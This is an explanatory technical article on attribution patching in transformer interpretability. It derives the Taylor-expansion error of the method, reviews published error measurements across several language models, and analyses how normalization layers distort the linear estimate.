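# Taylor-Expansion Error in Attribution Patching: Large Activation Differences, Normalization Layers and MLP Nonlinearities

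## What does a first-order estimate of a patch compute?

Attribution patching is a fast method for estimating how much each internal part of a neural network contributes to a particular output. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a model does in terms of its internal computations. Contribution here means how much the output would change if one internal value were replaced with its value on a slightly different input. Activation patching measures this change exactly by replacing the value and running the rest of the network again. Attribution patching skips the rerun and instead multiplies the change in the internal value by a gradient, the slope of the output with respect to that value. This treats the rest of the network as linear. Real networks are nonlinear, so the estimate has an error, which calculus can express exactly.

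### The model and the task

The networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits its prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, at each token position. According to an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a token embedding sets the stream's first value, a series of residual blocks follows, and an unembedding turns the final value into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Each block has an attention layer and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. Both layers take their input from the stream through a linear map and add their output back to it. An attention layer consists of several heads, which move information between positions. An MLP layer consists of neurons, each of which applies a fixed nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its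 inputs. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers often use, has 12 blocks with 12 heads each, a stream 768 numbers wide and 3,072 neurons per MLP layer.

Before the stream enters an attention or MLP layer, a normalization layer rescales it to a standard size, which matters a good deal for the error. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) writes this arrangement as x + F(LN(x)), where x is the stream, LN the normalization and F the layer, and calls it the default in modern language models. But according to *LayerRoPE* (2026), Gemma 2 normalizes both the input and the output of each block, and OLMo 2 normalizes only the output. GPT-2 also normalizes the stream once more just before the unembedding, so even the last block's output passes through a normalization layer before reaching the logits.

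The usual test case is the indirect-object task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, built it from sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names, so the correct next word is the other name. Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 Small's logit for the correct name exceeded its logit for the repeated name by 3.56 on average, and was higher in 99.3% of them. Wang and colleagues traced most of this behaviour to 26 of the model's attention heads.

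### Patching one activation

To find out which heads matter, one needs a second prompt for contrast. Nanda's 2023 post *Attribution Patching*, which introduced the method, uses the clean prompt "When John and Mary went to the store ...", where the correct next word is "Mary". The corrupted prompt changes only the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the correct next word. The computations the model uses to recognise English, or to work out that a name should come next, are the same on both prompts, so they cancel out in the comparison.

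The metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which is positive on the clean prompt and negative on the corrupted one. We run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations. We then run it on the corrupted prompt, but replace one head's output with the saved one and let all later layers recompute. If the metric rises toward its clean value, the head's output contained information about who the indirect object is. We repeat this for every head, neuron, or position. We can skip positions before the swapped name, because the two prompts are identical up to there and patching would change nothing.

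Patching can also copy corrupted activations into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this noising, call copying clean activations into the corrupted run denoising, and stress that the two are asymmetric. Suppose a later component C needs both A and B to be in their clean state. Restoring A alone in the corrupted run does nothing, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone in the clean run breaks C. If C needs only one of the two, restoring A alone repairs C, and corrupting A alone does nothing. So even the exact effects in the two directions can differ in size as well as in sign.

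Since papers differ on the direction, it is safer to name the runs by their role. The base run is the forward pass in which the patch happens, and the source run supplies the replacement value. Let a be the activation in the base run, δ the source value minus the base value, and M the metric as a function of that one activation, with the rest of the base run's inputs to the calculation held fixed. The exact effect of the patch is

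Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a).

Δ is always the patched metric minus the base metric. With the metric above, patching a head that carries the correct name gives a positive Δ when the corrupted run is the base and a negative Δ when the clean run is the base.

Nanda uses the corrupted run as the base, while *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) and *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) use the clean run. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses both. Its introduction describes copying clean values into a corrupted run, but its table of notation labels a as the clean activation. The algebra is the same for either base, but estimates from one don't carry over to the other because the gradient comes from a different run.

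### Replacing the rerun with a gradient

Exact patching requires one forward pass per component. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, so patching every neuron exactly would take 2.7 billion forward passes for one prompt pair, which is impractical.

Attribution patching replaces the change in M by its first-order Taylor approximation:

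M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ ∇M(a)·δ.

Each entry of the gradient ∇M(a) is the rate at which the metric changes as one number in the activation moves away from its base value. The dot product multiplies each rate by the amount the patch would change that number, then adds up the results. For a single neuron, this is the slope times the change in activation.

Attribution patching saves compute because a single backward pass gives the derivative of the metric with respect to every activation. The pass starts at the metric and works back to the embedding, applying the chain rule at each layer and reusing the derivatives already computed for later layers. Ordinary training computes these activation derivatives only as a step toward the derivatives of the weights, but attribution patching uses them directly. It takes one forward pass on the source prompt to record the source values, one forward pass on the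 base prompt to record the base values, and one backward pass on the base prompt to compute all the gradients. Each component's estimate is then a subtraction, a multiplication and a sum over numbers already in memory.

Nanda estimates the speedup for GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and about 1,200 heads. On a 100-token prompt, patching every head at every position takes 120,000 forward passes. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four, a 30,000-fold reduction. He concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because a sensible person would patch whole layers first and break down only the ones that mattered.

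Linearity also makes the estimates additive. The estimate for an attention layer's output is the sum of the estimates for its heads, and the estimate for a head is the sum over positions. The effects of exact patches don't add up this way, because when two components change together, their interaction also has an effect on the metric that neither single patch includes.

Scoring internal units by a first-order expansion is older than its use for patching. Kramár and colleagues trace it to work by Figurnov and by Molchanov and their co-authors in 2016 and 2017. Nanda's post linked it to activation patching in language models. He presented the result as an exploratory tool for generating hypotheses, which more rigorous methods would then check. The simplest check is to run exact patches on the components with the largest estimates. Kramár and colleagues turned this into a procedure of ranking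 all components by the absolute size of the estimate and then patching them exactly in that order.

That procedure catches overestimates but can miss underestimates. If the estimate is too large, an exact patch reveals the error and takes only one forward pass. If it is too small, the component ranks low on the list and the researcher may never test it. Nanda therefore considered false negatives much more serious than false positives.

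### The exact error

What does the estimate leave out? Picture the straight segment from a to a + δ, and let t run from 0 at the base value to 1 at the source value. At each point the metric has some slope in the direction of the patch, ∇M(a + tδ)·δ. Adding up the slopes along the whole segment gives the true effect:

Δ = ∫₀¹ ∇M(a + tδ)·δ dt.

Attribution patching takes the slope at t = 0 and assumes that it stays the same all the way. Its error, the true effect minus the estimate, therefore depends on how the slope changes. Integrating by parts gives

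E = ∫₀¹ (1 − t) δᵀH(a + tδ)δ dt.

H is the Hessian, the square table of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the numbers in the activation. The expression δᵀHδ is the curvature, a single number giving the rate at which the slope along the patch direction changes. The weight (1 − t) makes curvature near the base value count more than curvature near the source value, because an early change in slope affects the whole remaining stretch.

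This formula is exact if M has continuous second derivatives along the segment. If M is linear along the segment, the curvature is zero at every t, so the integral vanishes and attribution patching is exact, however much M curves in other directions.

Evaluating the integral would mean knowing the curvature at every point, so it helps to split it. Suppose first that H keeps its base value H(a) throughout. The weights (1 − t) integrate to ½, which leaves ½δᵀHδ. Everything else goes into a remainder Φ:

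E = ½δᵀHδ + Φ(δ).

To bound the remainder, Zhang and Wang assume that the Hessian cannot change too abruptly. At a fraction t of the way along, it differs from H(a) by at most L₃t‖δ‖, where ‖δ‖ is the length of the activation difference and L₃ is a constant that caps how fast the curvature can change with distance. (The difference between the two Hessians is measured by the most it can stretch any vector of length one.) Putting this into the integral leaves L₃‖δ‖³ times the integral of t(1 − t), which is 1/6, so

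|Φ(δ)| ≤ L₃‖δ‖³/6.

Doubling the activation difference δ doubles the estimate, which is linear in δ, but quadruples the leading error ½δᵀHδ and raises the upper bound on the remainder eightfold. For example, suppose a single activation has base value 0 and the metric is M(x) = x − x². The slope at 0 is 1 and the second derivative is −2 everywhere, so there is no remainder beyond the second-order term.

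| Activation difference δ | Estimate | True effect | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | −4 |

At δ = 0.5 the estimate is twice the true effect. At δ = 1 the estimate is nonzero although the true effect is zero, and at δ = 2 it has the wrong sign. The error grows from half the estimate to equal to it to twice it. In a real model the two prompts fix δ, but components differ widely in how much their activations change between the prompts. This is one reason to expect what Nanda observed, that the approximation is decent for head outputs and bad for the whole residual stream.

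The cubic bound holds for the true L₃, which nobody can read directly from a trained network. Zhang and Wang estimated L₃ by probing the Hessian at the start, middle and end of each segment, for every attention head on 20 prompts. With that estimate, the bound held for 82% of head–prompt pairs in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. The violations occur because three probes along one direction can only give a lower bound on L₃, so the estimate can be too small. In GPT-2, the violations were concentrated in the first layer, where the curvature changes fastest. The bound is better used to see how the error scales than as a guarantee for any particular head.

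A small curvature at the base value doesn't prove that the estimate is accurate either. Kramár and colleagues describe patches that move an activation out of a flat region of a nonlinear function, such as when an attention weight starts near zero. The slope at the base value is then close to zero, so the estimate is too, and an important component can end up at the bottom of the ranking. The curvature there can also be close to zero, in which case the leading term ½δᵀHδ doesn't reveal the error and almost the whole effect is in Φ.

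H describes the whole network between the patched activation and the metric, so any nonlinear operation there can contribute to it. Nanda lists five: the softmax that turns attention scores into weights, the multiplication of those weights by the values, the activation functions of MLP neurons, the rescaling in normalization layers, and the final softmax that turns logits into probabilities. The final softmax contributes nothing when the metric is a difference between two logits, because taking the logarithm of a softmax subtracts the same amount from every logit, and that amount cancels in the difference. Zhang and Wang's experiments use the log-probability of a single token, so the final softmax adds curvature because the amount doesn't cancel.

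## How large is the error, and for which activations?

Nanda plotted the estimate against the exact effect for many activations of GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task. The estimate was decent for head outputs, and it agreed well with the exact effect for most layer outputs and for the queries, keys and values from which a head computes its output. It was bad for the residual stream and for the first MLP layer, MLP0. Nanda attributed the error in the residual stream to the size of the patch, which replaces the entire input to later layers at that position. He gave an explanation specific to GPT-2 for MLP0, whose output later layers seem to use as a second token embedding. Only about 50,000 tokens are possible, so there may be no smooth path between the values for two tokens. He gave scatter plots rather than percentages, and only for one model and task.

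Later work mostly confirmed that attribution patching is inaccurate where it had done poorly before, but also found errors where it had seemed accurate. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) says it does particularly poorly on the residual stream. Kramár and colleagues did not test whole layers or residual streams, because a model has few enough of them to patch exactly. But they found a problem with queries and keys, where Nanda had seen good agreement. In Pythia-12B, on a prompt about which country a city is in, attribution patching ranked many queries and keys with large true effects far too low.

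Results for MLP layers also differ between studies. Nanda had found poor estimates only for MLP0. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), which Nanda co-authored, correlated estimates with exact effects over 100 indirect-object prompts in eight models. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006, so the estimates had practically no linear relation to the exact effects. The two results may be compatible, because extreme points can dominate a correlation, and one layer with very large wrong estimates could hide good estimates for the others. The two studies also used different models.

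### Measuring the error in percent

Zhang and Wang ran the broadest set of error measurements so far. They used seven models from five families, from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to Gemma-2-9B, and patched the components exactly to get the true effects. They had three tasks:

- The indirect-object task, where the corruption swaps a name.
- Factual completion, where the model has to supply the next word of a factual statement.
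- Greater-Than, with prompts of the form "The war lasted from the year 17XX to the year 17", where the model should continue with a number above XX.

For the last two tasks, the corruption replaces the token at position 3 with a random token from the vocabulary. This is cruder than a name swap and can turn the prompt into nonsense.

They measured each attention head's output before its final linear map, and the full residual stream vector after a block. They measured MLP neurons both before the nonlinear function (pre-activation) and after it (post-activation), sampling 256 pre-activation neurons per layer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, they measured the output of the whole MLP layer instead.

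The extra curvature from the log-probability metric seems to add little to the error. For 128 pre-activation neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, the error was 40.9% with log-probability, 38.9% with a logit difference and 33.3% with the raw logit, and the confidence intervals overlap.

Zhang and Wang's first error measure is the median relative error. They expressed the error as a percentage of the effect for each component on each prompt, then took the median over all cases. The table shows this median for the uncorrected estimate, with a dash where they report no figure.

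| Model | Heads | Post-activation neurons | Pre-activation neurons | MLP layer output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 5.1% | – | 32.8% | – | 42.1% |
| Pythia-410M | 4.1% | 4.3% | 35.2% | – | 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4% | – | – | 45.6% | – |
| Gemma-2-2B | 7.4% | – | – | – | – |
| Pythia-2.8B | – | 6.2% | 35.4% | – | – |

These results support Nanda's observation. The median error for the residual stream is eight times that for the heads in GPT-2 and eleven times in Pythia-410M. The residual-stream figures come from only 240 and 480 measurements, but the gap is far too wide to be noise. In GPT-2, the 95% interval is 36.8% to 47.4% for the residual stream and 4.1% to 6.1% for the heads.

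The two neuron columns are more surprising, because they describe the same intervention. Kramár and colleagues point out that an exact patch has the same effect whether it replaces a neuron's value before or after the nonlinear function. Only the gradient differs. Yet the median error is about eight times as large before the function as after it in Pythia-410M, and nearly six times as large in Pythia-2.8B. The post-activation estimate is better because it doesn't linearize the neuron's own nonlinearity. Pre-activation error barely changes between the two Pythia models, although one has seven times as many parameters as the other.

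Zhang and Wang's test on sparse autoencoder features suggests that the error in the residual stream comes from the size of the patch rather than its location. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. Zhang and Wang used autoencoders with 24,576 features at two layers of GPT-2 Small's residual stream, and patched about 2,500 features per layer one at a time on indirect-object prompts. The estimates correlated with the exact effects at 0.9996 or better. This result isn't directly comparable with the 42.1% for the whole stream, because the prompts were different and a high correlation allows for some relative error, but such good estimates would be hard to explain if the stream itself were the problem.

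### Why the most important heads have larger errors

A median error of 4% to 7% for attention heads sounds reassuring. But Zhang and Wang's main measure is the top-5 relative error, which gives a very different picture. They take the five components with the largest true effects, average the absolute errors of their estimates, and divide by the range of true effects (the largest minus the smallest). For attention heads, the uncorrected estimate has these top-5 errors:

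| Model | Indirect object | Greater-Than | Factual completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 18.1% | 44.1% | – |
| Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 35.7% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8% | – | 41.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.5% | 7.4% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 19.5% | 53.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | – | – | 60.8% |

The range is 7.4% to 68.7%, though the low end, from the Greater-Than task, is doubtful. Zhang and Wang note that the task needs two-digit numbers to be single tokens, but Gemma's tokenizer splits them in two, so the paper leaves out most of the other methods' results on that task. The next lowest figure is 14.8%.

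Factual completion has the largest error in every model tested on both it and another task. Random-token corruption can't be the whole reason, since Greater-Than uses it too and has much smaller errors in the same models. Model size doesn't explain much either. Llama-3.1-8B's error is in the middle of the range on the indirect-object task. On factual completion, Gemma-2-9B has a larger error than Gemma-2-2B, but Pythia-410M has a larger error than both.

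The two measures give very different results on the same model and task. For Pythia-410M's heads on 55 factual prompts, the median error is 4.1% and the top-5 error is 68.7%.

Suppose a model has 100 heads. Ninety-five have a true effect of 0.01, which attribution patching estimates to within 4%. The other five have a true effect of 1, which it estimates as 0.5. The median relative error is at most 4%, because the median falls among the 95 heads that hardly affect the output. The top-5 error is 0.5 divided by the range of true effects, 0.99, or about 51%.

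Real errors have roughly this shape. In their follow-up on exact measurements, Zhang and colleagues found that four components carried 80% of the total error in a GPT-2 example. Large errors are likely among the components with the largest effects, for two reasons. First, a component often has a large effect because its activation changed a lot between the prompts, and the error grows faster than the estimate as that change grows. Second, the true effect is the estimate plus the error, so selecting the components with the largest true effects favours those whose effects attribution patching underestimates.

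The two measures also have different denominators. The median error divides each error by that component's own effect, so a head with a tiny effect can have a very large but unimportant relative error. The top-5 error avoids this problem by using the same range for all five heads. It is the more relevant measure for finding the parts of a network that produce a behaviour.

Rankings show the same split. Zhang and Wang compare estimated and exact rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of heads and 0 if they agree on half of the pairs. It ranges from 0.35 for Pythia-410M on the indirect-object task to 0.72 for Gemma-2-2B on factual completion, so about 68% and 86% of pairs are in the right order if there are no ties. Although Gemma-2-2B on factual completion has the best overall ranking, its estimated top five includes only 47% of the true top five heads.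 For Pythia-410M on the same task, the overlap is 31%, or fewer than two heads on average. On the indirect-object task, it is between 78% and 88% in the four models with a reported figure.

### When is an activation difference large?

The activation difference δ depends on the corruption, so besides the random-token replacement, Zhang and Wang tried resampling, which takes the activation from another prompt in the set, and zeroing, which replaces it with zeros. For Gemma-2-2B's heads, the median error was 7.4% with random tokens, 16.1% with resampling and 18.3% with zeroing. One would expect this order if replacing one token disturbs most heads less than switching to another prompt or zeroing their output.

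This order doesn't hold everywhere. On the indirect-object task, zeroing gave a larger error than resampling in GPT-2 (13.2% against 4.9%) but a smaller one in Pythia-410M (9.4% against 13.3%). In Pythia-1B, random tokens gave the largest error, 42.6% against 12.8% for resampling. Zhang and Wang treat that run as an outlier. It had only 320 measurements and unusually large activation differences.

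Changing the corruption also changes the true effects that the estimate should match. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) uses exact patching to compare two corruptions on factual prompts in GPT-2 Large. Adding Gaussian noise concentrated the effects in the early and middle MLP layers more than replacing tokens did. A corruption with a small error is therefore not necessarily better, because patching with it may measure something different about the model.

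Kramár and colleagues tested an extreme case, using two unrelated snippets of text as the clean and corrupted prompts. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective at finding the components with the largest effects. They measured how many exact patches the search takes, not the error in each estimate, and estimates can rank components correctly even when their values are inaccurate.

The length of δ is not a reliable guide to the size of the error, at least when comparing models. Zhang and Wang found a median length of 4.81 for Gemma-2-2B's heads and 0.73 for GPT-2's, a ratio of 6.6. If the gradient and curvature were the same in both models, the leading error relative to the estimate would also be 6.6 times as large in Gemma, so GPT-2's median error of 5.1% would imply about 34% for Gemma. Gemma's actual median error is 7.4%, and its top-5 error on the indirect-object task is slightly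 lower than GPT-2's.

The remainder beyond the second-order term follows a similar pattern. Its median is about 19 times as large in Gemma (0.00035 against 0.000018), but the cubic bound would allow it to be nearly 290 times as large if the Hessian changed equally fast in both models. Zhang and Wang's estimates of L₃, the constant for how fast the Hessian changes, are about seven times smaller in Gemma. The bound also held more often in Gemma, but that doesn't by itself mean that the errors are small.

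The length of the activation difference δ can't by itself show how large the error is, because activations have no natural unit. Multiplying a head's output by ten and dividing the weights that read it by ten leaves the network's function unchanged. This makes δ ten times as long, the gradient ten times smaller and the Hessian a hundred times smaller, so the estimate, the curvature term and the true effect all stay the same. A difference is large in the relevant sense if the slope of the metric changes a lot along it.

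The raw length of an activation difference is also a poor guide to the error when comparing layers of the same model. In GPT-2, the median estimate of L₃ falls from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last, so for differences of the same length, the bound on the remainder is 650 times larger in the first layer. Zhang and Wang saw no such steady decline in Gemma. Length is more informative when the component and the direction of the patch stay the same, because a longer difference then goes further along the same curve.

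### A head that attribution patching nearly missed

Zhang and Wang describe one wrong ranking in detail, for head L4H11 in GPT-2 Small (layer 4, head 11, counting from zero). They describe it as a duplicate-token head (one that detects repeated tokens). On 50 indirect-object prompts, its true effect was 0.765, the seventh largest among the model's 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated 0.174, too small by a factor of 4.4, and ranked the head 27th.

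The missing part of the effect is 0.591. Zhang and Wang's second-order correction adds 0.230 to the estimate. If these figures are plain averages over the prompts, the curvature at the base value accounts for about 39% of the error, and the other 61% comes from the remainder Φ. The slope must therefore change along the patch in a way that the curvature at the base value doesn't capture. This is plausible for a head so early in the network, since its output still passes through the MLP layer of its own block and seven more blocks.

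Zhang and Wang call head L4H11 a representative case. They say attribution patching tends to underestimate heads with large activations on the clean prompt, because the name swap changes those activations the most. Their evidence is mainly L4H11 itself, so it is unclear how common the pattern is.

The rest of the ranking was very good. The estimated and true rankings shared 14 of their top 15 heads, 19 of their top 20, and 25 of their top 26. The one head missing from the estimated list each time must have been L4H11, which ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by estimate. The original study of the task identified 26 heads, and a researcher who used exact patches to check only that many of the largest estimates would have missed L4H11 by one place.

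## Why does LayerNorm or RMSNorm break the linear estimate?

Sixteen normalization layers lie between the output of head L4H11 and the logits: one before the MLP layer of its own block, two in each of the next seven blocks, and the final one before the unembedding. Each divides its input by a number that depends on that input, so it is nonlinear. A patch can therefore rescale a later layer's entire input, including information the patch did not change. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* notes that this links each component to almost every later one.

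### What the two layers compute

Let x be a residual stream vector with d entries. RMSNorm computes

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x/s, where s = √(‖x‖²/d + ε).

The normalization scale s is the root mean square of the entries, apart from ε, a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The model learns the weights γ, one for each entry, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean μ of the entries and adds a learned bias β:

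LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the entries, again with ε under the square root.

Only the division causes an error. As *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* explains, we can fold the mean subtraction, weights and bias into the neighbouring layers without changing what the network computes, but not the division. Because the standard deviation of x is the root mean square of x after subtracting the mean, LayerNorm is RMSNorm applied to the centred vector, plus a bias. The results below are for RMSNorm, and they also hold for LayerNorm if x and the activation difference δ are both centred first.

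Without γ and ε, what remains is

N(x) = √d · x/‖x‖.

The scaling step keeps the direction of x and sets its length to √d, which is about 27.7 in GPT-2 Small. Nanda compares it to projecting a point in the plane onto the unit circle and calls it almost linear.

### The gradient along the stream is zero

Nanda describes the derivative of this function in words. The matrix is worked out here from the definition. Entry i of the output is √d·xᵢ/‖x‖, and the derivative of ‖x‖ with respect to xⱼ is xⱼ/‖x‖. The quotient rule then gives the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output entry with respect to every input entry:

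J(x) = (√d/‖x‖) · (I − xxᵀ/‖x‖²).

I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. The second bracket removes the part of a vector that lies along x and keeps the rest. For x = (3, 4), the bracket's rows are (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36). This matrix maps (3, 4) to zero and leaves the perpendicular vector (4, −3) unchanged.

If the activation difference is perpendicular to x, the gradient along it is the same as if the normalization scale s were constant. If the difference is parallel to x, the gradient along it is zero, ignoring ε, because lengthening x raises the numerator and the scale by the same proportion. With ε included, a fraction ε/s² of the constant-scale value remains, which is one part in 100,000 if ε is 0.00001 and s is 1.

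For LayerNorm, the Jacobian is the same expression with the centred x, multiplied by the matrix that subtracts the mean. It therefore also gives zero for a patch that adds the same number to every entry. This causes no error, because such a patch doesn't change the output.

Because of the factor 1/‖x‖, the same head output changes the normalized stream half as much when the norm of the residual stream is twice as large. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) cites an earlier finding that this norm grows exponentially from layer to layer. An output of fixed size therefore changes the normalized stream more at early layers than at late ones.

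### Scaling or deleting the whole stream

The zero gradient has its clearest effect at the final normalization layer. Apart from a constant that comes from β, a metric such as the difference between two logits is linear in the normalized stream. (In GPT-2 Small that constant isn't negligible. Nanda found that it raises the "John" logit by about one relative to the "Mary" logit.) If we ignore the constant and the patch multiplies the whole stream x by some factor, the activation difference is parallel to x, so attribution patching estimates zero effect whatever the factor is.

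The estimate of zero is correct when the patch scales the stream by any positive factor, because N(x) depends only on the direction of x. If the patch deletes the stream, the estimate is still zero, but the true effect is −M, where M is the metric's base value, because the normalized stream and the metric both become zero. If the patch reverses the sign of the stream, the true effect is −2M, and the estimate is again zero.

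The same problem arises when we delete the pieces one at a time. Suppose we estimate the effect of subtracting each piece (the embeddings and every layer's output) from the final residual stream, holding the other pieces fixed. The estimates are additive, so they sum to the estimate for deleting everything, which is zero. Negative estimates must therefore cancel the positive ones exactly, however large the metric is.

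For earlier residual streams, the estimate isn't exactly zero. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a note on transformer architecture, points out that adding a vector to the stream at one layer also changes the outputs of later layers, so the stream further on doesn't change by that vector alone. These extra changes are nonlinear, partly because of normalization. The note therefore argues against assuming that the stream is linear just because layers add their outputs to it.

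Let h be the residual stream just before the last MLP layer F, and let N be the normalization applied to F's input, so the final stream is y = h + F(N(h)). Multiplying h by a positive factor leaves N(h) and the MLP's output unchanged. But it changes h's share of the sum, so y points in a slightly different direction. The final normalization layer doesn't cancel a change of direction, so the gradient along h is usually not zero.

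The Jacobian at y maps y to zero, and y is the sum of h and the MLP output, so the Jacobian must give opposite results for these two parts. The estimated effect of deleting h is therefore the same as the estimated effect of doubling the MLP's output in the final stream. The true effect of deleting h is quite different, since it removes almost everything the model has computed at that position and leaves the MLP layer with an input of zero.

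This argument requires each layer to normalize its input. It wouldn't work for OLMo 2, which normalizes only the outputs, because scaling h would change the MLP layer's input.

### The size of the patch relative to the stream

Real patches rarely lie exactly along the stream. To describe a general one, let u be the direction of x and v the perpendicular direction in which the patch moves it, both of length one. Then

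δ = ‖x‖(a·u + b·v),

where a and b are now plain numbers. If a is 0.1, the patch lengthens the stream by a tenth of its length along its own direction. If b is 0.1, it moves the stream sideways by that much.

The patched stream has length ‖x‖·R, with R = √((1 + a)² + b²). Dividing by this length gives the exact normalized output, in units of √d:

- (1 + a)/R along u, where the base value is 1.
- b/R along v, where the base value is 0.

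The first-order estimate is 1 along u and b along v, so it contains no change along u. The table compares the exact and estimated changes for several patches.

| a | b | Exact change along v | Estimated change along v | Exact change along u (estimate: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.0995 | 0.1 | −0.005 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 1 | −0.29 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.95 | 3 | −0.68 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 1 | −0.11 |
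| −0.5 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | −0.5 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

For a sideways patch a tenth as long as the stream, the estimate along v is off by half a percent. A patch to a single head is roughly this small, because the head's output is one of many that make up the stream. When the patch is as long as the stream, the estimate is 41% too large, and when it is three times as long, the estimate is more than three times the exact value. Normalization fixes the length of the exact output, so it can never exceed 1 in any direction, but the estimate grows in proportion to b without limit. In the fourth row, the patch also lengthens the stream along the stream's own direction, which raises the scale further and makes the estimate more than twice the exact value.

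Zhang and Wang treat LayerNorm as practically linear "in its operating regime", which is fair for the first row but not the others.

For a normalization layer, the size of an activation difference should be measured relative to the norm of the residual stream. Doubling both x and δ leaves a and b unchanged, so the error in the normalized output stays the same. Nanda makes this point when explaining why the first layers' outputs are hard to estimate. The stream contains little else at that stage, so patching one of these outputs is a relatively large change.

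### The second-order terms

Expanding the exact expressions in powers of a and b, and keeping terms up to the second order, gives

- 1 − b²/2 along u,
- b − ab along v.

The term −ab appears because changing the length of the stream rescales the part the patch adds. If the patch is exactly perpendicular, a is zero and this term disappears. The leading error along v is then −b³/2, which is why the estimate in the first row of the table is so accurate.

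The term −b²/2 remains even when the patch is perpendicular to the residual stream. A perpendicular patch still makes the stream longer, so normalization shrinks the original activation. A linear metric with base value M therefore loses about M·b²/2, whatever the direction of v. With GPT-2 Small's average logit difference of 3.56 and a b of 0.1, the loss is about 0.018 logits. This is negligible for a head with an effect of half a logit, but it could exceed the whole effect of an unimportant head. Because the loss is proportional to M, it is also a reason to prefer a difference between two logits, which usually has a smaller base value than a single logit.

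The expansion is only useful for small patches. For a = b = 1, it gives an output of 0 along v, but the exact value is 0.45.

### Replacing the whole stream

Deleting the stream is an extreme case. A more common patch replaces it with the stream x′ from the source run, which may have about the same length but point in a different direction. Let θ be the angle between the two streams. If their lengths are equal, a is cos θ − 1, b is sin θ, and R is 1. The estimate along v is then exact, and all the error is along u. The fifth row of the table is for θ = 60°.

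At the final normalization layer, this gives a simple formula for the metric. Write M for its base value and M′ for its source value, again without the constant from β. The true effect is M′ − M, but the first-order estimate is

M′ − M·cos θ.

The estimate is off by M(1 − cos θ), which depends on the base value M and the angle θ but not on how much the metric changes. With θ = 60° again, if the metric goes from 3 to −3, the true effect is −6 and the estimate is −4.5. If it goes from 3 to 2, the true effect is −1 and the estimate is +0.5, which has the wrong sign. If the lengths differ, the estimate is also scaled by ‖x′‖/‖x‖.

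Nanda expected patches of the residual stream near the final layer to work almost perfectly, because little nonlinear computation remains between there and the logits. To his surprise, LayerNorm completely broke the estimate. The formula shows that one normalization layer can produce a large error even with nothing else between the patch and the logits.

He guessed that the problem doesn't matter much for small patches. In a high-dimensional space, two vectors are almost perpendicular unless something correlates them. The cosine of the angle between two random directions in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions is typically about 0.036. Most of the residual stream's contents are also unrelated to the circuit under study, so a head's output should be mostly perpendicular to the stream and short compared with it. The near-perfect correlations that Zhang and Wang found for single sparse autoencoder features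 fit this explanation.

Nanda suggested treating the normalization scale as a constant. He thought this was principled if the model doesn't use LayerNorm to compute anything, but "pretty broken" if it does.

### How much one head changes the scale

A head's output isn't a random vector, though. Rushing and Nanda studied self-repair, in which the rest of a model compensates for the loss of a head. They found that the final normalization layer contributes to self-repair, although they had expected attention and MLP layers to do nearly all of it.

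Their exact formula applies to a head in the last layer of a model such as Pythia, where the attention and MLP layers of a block read the same input. Nothing but the final normalization layer then comes after the head. If S and S′ are the normalization scales before and after the patch, the logit of the correct token changes by

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1)·logit + (S/S′)·ΔDE.

ΔDE is the change in the head's own contribution to the logit, measured at the old scale. The first term is the effect of rescaling the original logit. In the notation above, S/S′ is 1/R.

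For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda measured S/S′ on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most to the correct logit. The ratio was mostly within a few percent of 1, which shows that this head makes little difference to the scale. A patch can still be large when the ratio is close to 1, since a large rotation leaves the length unchanged.

The ratio exceeded 1 on about 91% of these tokens when the replacement output came from unrelated text, and on all of them when the replacement was zero. Removing the head therefore usually shortened the stream. For another last-layer head in the same model, removal shortened it by around 5%. Rushing and Nanda suggest that heads often write in a direction that the rest of the stream already shares, especially when several components support the same next token. For such a patch, *a* therefore tends to be negative, whereas it would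 average zero for random directions.

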